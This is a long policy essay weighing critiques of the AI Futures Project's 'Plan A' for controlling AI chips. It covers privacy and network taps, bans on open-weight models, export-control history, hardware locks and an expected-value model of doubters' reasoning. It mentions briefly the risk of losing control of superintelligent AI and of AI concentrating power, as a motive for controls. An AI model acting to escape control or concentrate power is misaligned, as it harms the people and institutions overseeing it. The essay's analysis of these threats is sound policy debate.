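This is a fair reply to anyone who favours one of those other courses. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A only "the least bad plan we currently know of" in the subtitle of its announcement, and critics seldom say what they would do instead. But the reply depends on Plan A spreading power among many companies. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses about 70 per cent confidence that Plan A would produce many roughly equal AI systems, and suggests that achieving this may require a better plan.

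Another reader argued that any plan for handling the dangers of AI without concentrating power has a variant that is identical except that it gives the power to whoever carries it out. Plan A without zero retention is an example of such a variant. The reader said governments would always choose the variant because it gives them the same safety and more control, and concluded that only a complete shutdown of frontier AI could avoid concentrating power.

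That argument goes too far, because governments often accept limits on themselves when voters or courts insist, or when politicians fear what their opponents would do with the same powers. A shutdown could also go wrong, with governments stopping everyone else's AI development while secretly continuing their own.

A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Safeguards tend to survive when a negotiating party wants them. China will insist on verifying American data centres, and the United States will insist on verifying Chinese ones. Neither government has much reason to insist that the other protect its citizens' privacy, so that protection would have to come from domestic politics. American voters might secure it, but Chinese citizens have far less chance of doing so.

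The critic also had trouble telling which parts of the scenario were forecasts and which were wishes. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* presents the adoption of its policies as a recommendation and their effects as a prediction. Zero retention is one of those policies, so the scenario gives no evidence that real governments would adopt it or keep it once it became inconvenient.

### What people lose without open-weight models

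Alexander accepts that banning new open-weight models reduces freedom, but he doubts that people would keep getting them for long even without a ban. Recent ones cost more than $100 million to train. If that rises to $10 billion by 2030, few companies will want to give their models away.

Governments may also step in first. In 2026 the US government banned Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. Alexander expects open-weight models, which can't be safeguarded this way, to match Fable within 6 to 12 months if trends hold.

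Alexander, the plan's best-known defender, is less sure than the planners that published research would be an adequate substitute. A less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never require anyone to publish the research. Washington could also order foreign companies to block American users, and he thinks they would comply. His concern is close to the critic's objection about zero retention.

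The critic argues that open-weight models matter even to people who never download one. A medium-sized company can run one on servers it controls, and users can buy access from small providers that specialise in privacy. The critic compares this with strong encryption. If enough people use encryption, the police can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it when they need to.

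A reader suggested that companies under Plan A would compete on privacy because the rules would stop them from competing on model capability. European governments would want secure AI for their own secrets and might audit one another's providers. The critic doubted that foreigners would get access to such a service or that governments would care enough about privacy to offer it. When asked, the critic called the chance that people could still run competitive open models at home throughout an intelligence explosion "pretty low". So Plan A would probably take away something people were about to lose anyway, which makes it less to blame for the loss. The critic does not see this as a reason to stop fighting for open models.

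Dropping the ban would carry its own risk. When a reader warned that terrorists would use open models to engineer pandemics, someone defending the plan replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that the defences built in the early 2030s of the scenario might be enough to prevent the worst. Anyone who finds that too risky has to accept either the ban or some other way of keeping dangerous models off private computers.

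### Can regulators tell an AI chip from a gaming card?

Many of the readers who objected to Alexander's essay were worried about their own computers. He had assured them that nobody would take away a laptop or a phone. Some replied that they owned, or hoped to buy, powerful workstations built from old server parts, and one said he hated the idea of hardware that controlled what he could do with it. Alexander's rule of thumb, that a device costing less than $40,000 cannot contain an H100, doesn't reassure these readers. Data-centre chips become much cheaper second-hand, and under Plan A their owners would need permission to resell them.

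A gaming card and an AI chip differ more in some respects than in others. The table compares two Nvidia products from 2022.

| | RTX 4090 (gaming) | H100 (data centre) | H100 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at release | $1,599 | $34,000 | 21 times the price |
| Training arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 165 | 990 | 6 times |
| Memory | 24 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 3 times |
| Memory speed, gigabytes a second | 1,008 | 3,350 | 3 times |
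| Link to other chips, gigabytes a second | 64 | 900 | 14 times |

A dollar buys about three and a half times as much arithmetic on the gaming card as on the H100. AI companies pay more for the H100 because of its memory and fast links, which let thousands of chips work on one model. Regulators can read all of this from a specification sheet, without looking at anyone's work. But strict controls on the H100 would give people a reason to find ways to train on the cheaper card.

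American export controls show how a line between the two can move. The rule of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the link test and relied on computing performance, so the controls also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Nvidia then made a slightly slower 4090 for Chinese gamers.

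Some of Alexander's readers predicted that a company would design a chip just under the limit and officials would respond with a broader rule that also covered ordinary hardware. This happened within a year. However, the rule applied to exports, Americans could still buy the card freely, and nobody searched gamers' computers. In January 2026 the government loosened its limits for China. The case shows that a limit can quickly reach gaming hardware, but not that it leads to surveillance of its owners.

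### A chip that cannot train AI

If consumer hardware grew too powerful, Plan A's preferred response would be for manufacturers to redesign it so that it could not train AI. Taken literally, this is impossible for any useful graphics card, because games and AI training both depend on multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. In practice, the redesign would have to make the chip too slow at training for anyone to use it for that purpose.

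Nvidia already limits AI training on its gaming cards to some extent, for commercial reasons. AI training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the results in 32-bit precision. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, does this at half its top speed, while the more expensive RTX 6000, built on the same chip design, does it at full speed. Manufacturers could widen the gap, but a severe limit might harm gamers, because games now use small AI models to sharpen their pictures. It would also affect students who train small models at home.

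Software locks have a poor record. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card that was meant to run at half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners could bypass it completely. A lock against AI training would be harder to design, since training methods keep changing. It would also have to examine what the owner was running, which is the kind of feature Alexander's readers fear, even if the card reported nothing to anyone.

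Slow links between cards seem the best option. A gamer with one card would lose nothing, a student could still train a small model, and someone with 10,000 cards would have trouble combining them to train a large one. Nvidia removed the connector for linking cards when it replaced the RTX 3090 with the 4090, and gaming went on as before. This protection would weaken if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections.

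### Would the limits creep downward?

Alexander's argument that nobody could secretly use home computers relies on the planners' estimate that a frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

That share shrinks as training methods improve. At the slow rate mentioned earlier, the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds a year, so after five years, training a model equal to today's best would take 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of today's devices. If there are about eight billion devices, that is roughly 2 to 3 million. Criminals have secretly taken over that many computers before, though never to train a large model, and home internet connections would still be a serious obstacle.

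Plan A would try to slow this progress by banning some training methods, and its planners don't expect a sudden leap. According to one reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, discoveries that work with far less computing than the frontier uses are historically rare. But the plan would also make companies publish their research. If a dangerous method that needed little computing appeared, people everywhere could read about it, and regulators would have little time to decide what to do about the computers already in people's homes.

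Whether governments would need to act depends on how dangerous a 2026 model trained at home would be by then. They could ignore it if the licensed companies were well ahead and defences had improved. But if it could still help someone start a pandemic, they would be under pressure to restrict gaming cards, despite the promises in Plan A. Alexander's promise about laptops therefore depends on a forecast of how dangerous such models will be.

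### How much of each case survives

Alexander ends by asking opponents to name specific downsides instead of calling the plan a surveillance state. He is right that the chip rules alone don't amount to one. Governments can license factories, count chips and audit data centres without learning what anyone says to a chatbot. The drug comparison supports him on factories and warehouses. But he never discusses the taps in his essay, so he has not shown that the whole plan is equally harmless.

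The critic is right that Plan A would bring most of the world's AI use within reach of government equipment, remove the main alternative, and leave privacy to rules that each government could change at home. But the critic has not shown that governments would have to read the traffic to enforce the deal, and the hash-based designs suggest that they wouldn't. Writing those designs into law, having independent courts enforce them, and making much wider use of zero retention would answer much of the objection, though mainly in countries whose governments obey their courts.

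Alexander also points out that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan soon. In the scenario, it stays politically unthinkable until 2028 or 2029, when the danger has become hard to miss. That answers people who think such strict rules are premature, but the timing could be bad for privacy. Frightened governments negotiating in a hurry are likely to settle how they will check on each other before they settle protections for their own citizens.

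## Critics who doubt superintelligence and still oppose chip controls

Many people who call chip controls authoritarian also doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the correlation "remarkably high". He and Scott Alexander suspect that these critics' reasoning is flawed.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander writes that critics usually reject Plan A if it carries any risk at all, because they consider its benefit, saving the world from dangerous AI, merely "speculative". But a dictatorship that grows out of chip licences is speculative too, so a critic who ignores dangerous AI on those grounds and treats dictatorship as certain is applying a double standard. Alexander adds that large technology companies have already gained an outsized share of power, so this danger is no longer speculative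 in the same sense.

Mowshowitz suspects that people who want to worry about governments choose not to believe in superintelligence, or that both attitudes come from a conviction that the economy will always stay roughly normal. The correlation between doubting superintelligence and opposing controls is weak evidence for this. Someone who expects no great danger from AI sees mainly the drawbacks of controlling it, so doubters would tend to oppose controls even if they all reasoned perfectly.

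Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon "should absolutely not want to implement Plan A, or anything like Plan A", and writes that they should say so plainly. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander similarly concedes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. He adds that in that case none of it matters much either way, but he overlooks the drawbacks of any controls a government had already adopted.

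### Lee, Naam and Thiel

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found Plan A so implausible that he was not sure where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. He has argued that a million fast AI systems might design a rocket much sooner than human engineers could, but someone would still have to build and test it. Much of a company's knowledge also exists only in its workers' heads.

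The reaction Mowshowitz quotes doesn't mention dictatorship, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to it. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, is a better test because he makes both claims. He concluded that Plan A's restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the planners mean to prevent authoritarianism but calls their plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". He also considers a runaway improvement in AI software improbable, because each further gain requires much more effort than the last.

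Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and plausibly antisocial AI. Mowshowitz doubts it, because in his experience people who ask for such evidence keep raising the standard. He also accuses Naam of comparing Plan A with a world in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. That comparison is reasonable for Naam, who thinks that outcome is likely without Plan A, but it won't persuade believers in superintelligence, who don't think such a world is possible.

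Naam's comparison with the 20th-century ideologies under which governments killed tens of millions of people is harder to defend. Those governments relied on armies and secret police. He would need to explain how a government gets from licensing data centres to anything like that.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in a June 2025 interview that people's default answer to existential risks is world government. For AI, he said, this would mean controlling all the computers and logging every keystroke, and he wondered whether that would be worse than the risks it was meant to prevent. In the same interview, he guessed that AI was about as important as the internet of the late 1990s.

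These views are compatible. A world government could be very hard to remove even if it had only ordinary computers, because there would be no foreign army to defeat it and no neighbouring country to shelter its opponents. But Thiel was describing something much closer to Bostrom's universal surveillance than to the proposals of 2025 and 2026. Plan A has no world regulator, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues exempts anyone with 16 or fewer H100s. His objection applies to these proposals only if governments later extend the controls to home computers.

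Douthat also asked whether the kind of ruler Thiel feared might use the tools that Thiel's own companies were building. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that. The question was fair, because a government can buy surveillance software without controlling any AI chips.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction

The doubters' most developed case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models.

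Like other critics, they expect cheaper training to force governments into "increasingly draconian measures". They add that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule.

They also think successful restrictions would make society more fragile. With fewer companies offering models, many products would depend on the same model, and a single flaw could expose them all. Computer worms exploited this uniformity in the 2000s, when so many machines ran Windows. A policy of keeping AI scarce can also fail all at once if someone leaks a model's parameters. And if only a few companies have the expertise to build leading models, only their employees have the access needed for some safety research.

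Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, through measures such as earlier warning of attacks, legal protection for whistle-blowers and better defences for software. Most such measures would help however AI develops. Others, such as encouraging open models, would help with ordinary AI but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the latter cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

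Mowshowitz supports this kind of defensive work but says it won't be enough against superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "inescapable" tension between containing a superintelligence, which would require central control, and preventing people from abusing AI, which requires spreading it widely.

They returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call a measure "extraordinary" if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal law-making. They consider US export controls on chips "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, so at least these two doubters don't regard every chip control as a step into dictatorship.

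By these critics' standard, the Chip Security Act is fairly ordinary, since it responds to smuggling that has already happened and goes through Congress. The Commerce Department's private letter of June 2026 is much less ordinary.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions will escalate. They argue that open-weight models are at most months behind the leading ones, so mild restrictions can delay others by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to capable models over the internet. They ask supporters of strong measures to say where they would stop, for instance whether they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

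The gap of a few months is weaker evidence against Plan A than against controls imposed by one country. Open-weight models stay close behind largely because Chinese companies keep publishing them, and a joint agreement could stop those companies from publishing new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the necessary cooperation to be unprecedented. That is a reason to doubt that governments will agree, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be oppressive.

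Their question about limits is more useful. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have officials track where researchers work. Critics don't need to predict a gradual slide towards such measures, because the proposals already include them.

### Does Krier doubt superintelligence?

Séb Krier, who works on policy for advanced AI at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A. The AI Futures Project quotes them at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier argues that the machinery of the state has made past horrors possible more often than commerce has. He thinks Plan A would give governments the structures they need for "deep repression and control", including network taps and the power to shut down most training. He says the system would detect a country that broke the deal but would not prevent a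 government from abusing the system itself.

He would rather societies proceed by trial and error and take precautions only against narrow dangers such as biological weapons. The planners reply that Plan A allows more trial and error than a race does, because it gives companies ten more years to experiment before superintelligence.

They answer that the US government already has most of the power Krier fears. A president can take over an AI company using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry, or ruin it by blocking exports of its models. They ask how Plan A would add to this. One reader replied that such a move currently uses up a president's political capital and may fail in court. This difference matters because officials can use equipment that is already connected much more easily than a power they must first defend in public. One of the plan's authors later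 conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are today, which is a downside for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

The same author thought that nearly everything else in the dispute depended on whether one believes in superintelligence. Krier had anticipated this argument and called it "missing the point". He rejects the assumption that a highly capable AI must be a single entity with drives of its own, and he thinks a sudden, uncontrollable leap is unlikely. He says his view isn't about how capable AI will become.

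The author cited Krier's disbelief in 50 per cent economic growth in 2032 and in robots quickly replacing almost all labour as evidence that he is really a doubter. The author also cited a model Krier had posted in which people still have jobs after superintelligence. Another reader objected that someone can hold these views without having low expectations of AI's abilities. Laws and organisations can slow its adoption, and customers may pay extra for things that people make.

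The author answered that people who point to such obstacles usually expect weaker AI than he does. He has in mind vast numbers of systems that think 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people, and he doubts that they could have only small effects.

Krier's words suggest that he expects capable AI but not the dangerous kind that Plan A is meant to prevent. That is enough to make his position consistent, because if superintelligence arrives as obedient tools, there is less need to slow it down and more reason to fear a state that controls it.

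### The charge as a calculation

A formula can show when a doubter is being inconsistent. Let p be the chance of superintelligence during the period in question, and B the benefit of the controls if it comes. H1 is the harm that the controls do to liberty in that case, and H0 is the harm they do if AI stays ordinary. The value of the controls, compared with having none, is:

p(B − H1) − (1 − p)H0

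Suppose a doubter gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance and sets B at 30, H1 at 20 and H0 at 0.5. These values are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The expected gain if superintelligence arrives is 0.05 × (30 − 20), or 0.5, and the expected harm if it doesn't is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. The controls therefore have a small net benefit of 0.025.

If the doubter multiplies the benefit by 5 per cent but counts the dictatorship in full, the result is 0.05 × 30 − 20, or −18.5, and the controls look disastrous. This is the error Alexander has in mind. H1 is so large because powerful AI could replace the soldiers and informers on whom a dictator depends, and the doubter gives AI like that only a 5 per cent chance.

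But a doubter can also reject the controls without making this mistake. If H0 is 2 instead of 0.5, the value of the controls is 0.5 − 1.9, or −1.4. The controls break even when p equals H0 / (B − H1 + H0), so when p is close to that threshold, a small change in H0 can determine whether they are worth having.

| Harm if AI stays ordinary (H0) | Value of the controls at p = 5% | Chance of superintelligence at which they break even |
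|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.405 | 1% |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | 5% |
| 2 | −1.4 | 17% |
| 5 | −4.25 | 33% |

The formula also separates the doubters from critics who believe in superintelligence. If H1 is larger than B, the controls are harmful at any value of p, which is roughly thedavidsj's position on draconian controls. Kokotajlo and Scher's group disagree with him about H1 because they expect the race itself to produce a dictatorship. They think the controls would protect liberty, and H1 might be negative.

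Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says in remarks Mowshowitz quotes that the critics don't seem to treat superintelligence itself as something that could concentrate power. He thinks this makes sense if AI is a normal technology but makes no sense if superintelligence is nearly certain by 2040, and he says he has no idea which is the case.

None of the doubters discussed here clearly makes the error in the calculation. Naam comes closest, because he speaks of a recipe for authoritarianism without saying how likely that result is. Alexander attributes the argument to "critics" in general. He is right to fault it, but people can doubt superintelligence and oppose Plan A without using it.

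### What could make H0 large?

A doubter who wants to reject the controls has to show that they would do real damage in a world of ordinary AI.

Chip controls could hold back innovation. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If ordinary AI would eventually raise it by 5 per cent, delaying that gain by a year would cost about $6 trillion. The training cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty could easily cause such a delay, since several existing models exceed it. Plan A's limit on capability might cost much less, because it would rise to the level of the best human experts. If AI never reached that level, the limit would hardly matter, although companies would still have to move their chips and work under inspection.

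Loss of privacy could also be serious without superintelligence. If network taps gave officials the plain text of people's exchanges with a model, officials could read their business plans and medical questions, however capable the model was. A register of large chip clusters would add almost no loss of privacy to H0.

Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise the precedent that AI controls would set. Governments had to build the system for controlling nuclear weapons only once, but AI won't be the last digital technology that is both useful and dangerous. If predicted harm is enough to justify licensing AI, governments can use the same reasoning for the next such technology, and their powers over what people may build and publish will keep growing.

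The history these critics cite is mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower rule, which applied to people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, but courts and later officials removed most of these limits. However, terrorism with dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance, which the critics present as an increase in power that society accepted.

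In the encryption case, people had to fight for years, and some printed the code on T-shirts in protest. A doubter can reasonably count that struggle as a harm even though the government eventually gave way. But to set H0 near 20, the value given to H1 above, the doubter would need to explain how chip controls could lead to a lasting dictatorship with only ordinary AI. Thiel's world government is one way that could happen, but none of the current proposals would create it.

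### Can anyone estimate these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation. They argue that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, or work it out from known rules, as a poker player does with a hand of cards. The estimates are therefore personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that nobody can reliably measure a policy's consequences, or even be sure whether it would raise or lower the risk.

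Narayanan and Kapoor also define "speculative" precisely, which gives doubters a partial answer to Alexander. A risk is speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100 per cent, and more measurements resolved it. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because everyone knows it is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative, like the asteroid. Abuse of state power would not be speculative, since governments have often abused their powers.

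This only partly justifies treating the two dangers differently. Chip controls have never led to a lasting dictatorship, so that danger is speculative too. A speculative risk can also deserve action before anyone knows whether it is real. If an asteroid might hit in seven years and a mission to deflect it takes five years to prepare, waiting for certainty could leave too little time to stop it.

Their other objection concerns legitimacy, which a calculation leaves out. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So they prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This principle is a stronger argument against a ban on publishing research than against a chip register, which would have other uses. Applied strictly, though, it could also prevent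 a government from acting on a real danger until nearly everyone agreed about it, so doing nothing is not neutral either.

### Objections that have nothing to do with dictatorship

Some doubters oppose chip controls for purely economic reasons. An example is the Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), on the decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan had called the decision "nuts". He and a co-author argued that much depended on whether AI was accelerating towards superintelligence or reaching a plateau, and that the United States should tighten its controls if AI was accelerating.

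The commentary frames the question the same way but reaches the opposite answer. If superintelligence were close and needed chips that only America could supply, delaying China by a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. But its author thought that progress from larger models had "hit a wall" and that Chinese companies were building good models anyway. Strict controls would then mainly cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers replace them.

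Lost sales are part of H0 in the formula, and the argument doesn't involve liberty. The commentary describes the customer checks in the January 2026 rule without objecting to them. The charge of inconsistency therefore doesn't apply here.

The argument has factual problems. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, its index of the best models' capabilities was still rising by about 14 points a year, with no sign of a plateau. The success of Chinese companies doesn't prove that they didn't need advanced American chips, since smugglers had brought many into China. The commentary's example of a model built entirely on Chinese chips, Zhipu's GLM-5, is better evidence.

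In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) writes that the economic argument in the Plan A scenario is weak even if one accepts its technological claims, and this makes him wonder about the policy advice based on it. Mowshowitz also finds the growth forecasts too optimistic, but he thinks the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower. They would if the main danger is losing control of AI, but the promised dividends for citizens, which help make the plan attractive, would be much smaller.

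Other critics fully expect superintelligence, so arguing that it is coming wouldn't answer their objections. One reader of the reply to Krier said this expectation was central to some of his concerns about Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* includes objections that start from the plan's own premises, and Jeremy Howard explicitly assumed powerful AI when he warned about licensing.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

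People disagree about the value of p, and the forecasts in the table are not all about the same event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, which is less capable than superintelligence.

| Forecaster | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
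| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence, if nobody slows it down | 2030 in its default scenario |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
| Expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

The Decoder reported Clark's estimate in May 2026, and the Metaculus date is from July. The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. Its definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

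The median expert on that panel gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Combined with the median date, this suggests about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. A doubter who uses 5 per cent for the next few years is therefore within the range of expert opinion, but would need a special reason to use the same figure for the period up to 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

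Someone who trusts the later dates has another reason to oppose controls now. If superintelligence is 25 years away, a strict regime adopted today would do its ordinary harm for all 25 years, so H0 would be much larger than for a regime that lasts five years.

### Waiting until the danger is plain

Alexander's point that governments won't adopt Plan A until the danger is hard to miss also answers this objection. For now, he wants supporters to publicise the idea and take low-risk, reversible steps so that the plan is ready for a crisis.

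The formula shows why this could satisfy a doubter. With H0 at 2, the controls were worth −1.4. Now suppose governments adopt them only after a warning sign, which would appear in 90 per cent of worlds where superintelligence is coming and in 5 per cent of worlds where it isn't. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.9 × 10, or 0.45, and the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.05 × 2, or 0.095. The plan is then worth about +0.36, so the same doubter should support it.

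The result depends on the quality of the warning. If false alarms appeared in 30 per cent of ordinary worlds, the value would fall to −0.12. It would also fall if a late warning made the controls less effective. If waiting reduced B from 30 to 20, the benefit would only equal the harm to liberty, and the plan would not be worth adopting.

Buterin has suggested agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, a super-pandemic or an attack with autonomous weapons. If enough of them appeared, a slowdown would have more legitimacy. Doubters could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear, and people worried about AI could accept it because they expect to see them. But a natural pandemic could set off a false alarm, and a superintelligence might be close before unemployment reached 25 per cent.

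Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would expect the parties to honour it. He says AI developers have already rushed past several points that people once considered obvious warning signs. Doubters worry instead that officials will declare an emergency too easily. Mowshowitz cites Covid to show that governments can suddenly adopt measures that seemed impossible a few weeks earlier, and that planning ahead would have helped. But Covid also gives the doubters some support, because it shows how quickly a frightened public may accept severe limits on its freedom.

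A law could reduce the danger of false alarms by defining the signs narrowly, requiring a vote in the legislature and ending the controls automatically unless legislators renewed them. Preparations would need similar care, because some are harder to reverse than Alexander hopes. A government can repeal a reporting rule and delete a register, but it cannot easily remove an off-switch from millions of chips already installed.

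People can agree on some preparations without agreeing about superintelligence. Kokotajlo's near-term suggestions include protecting whistle-blowers, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same because it would help however AI turns out.
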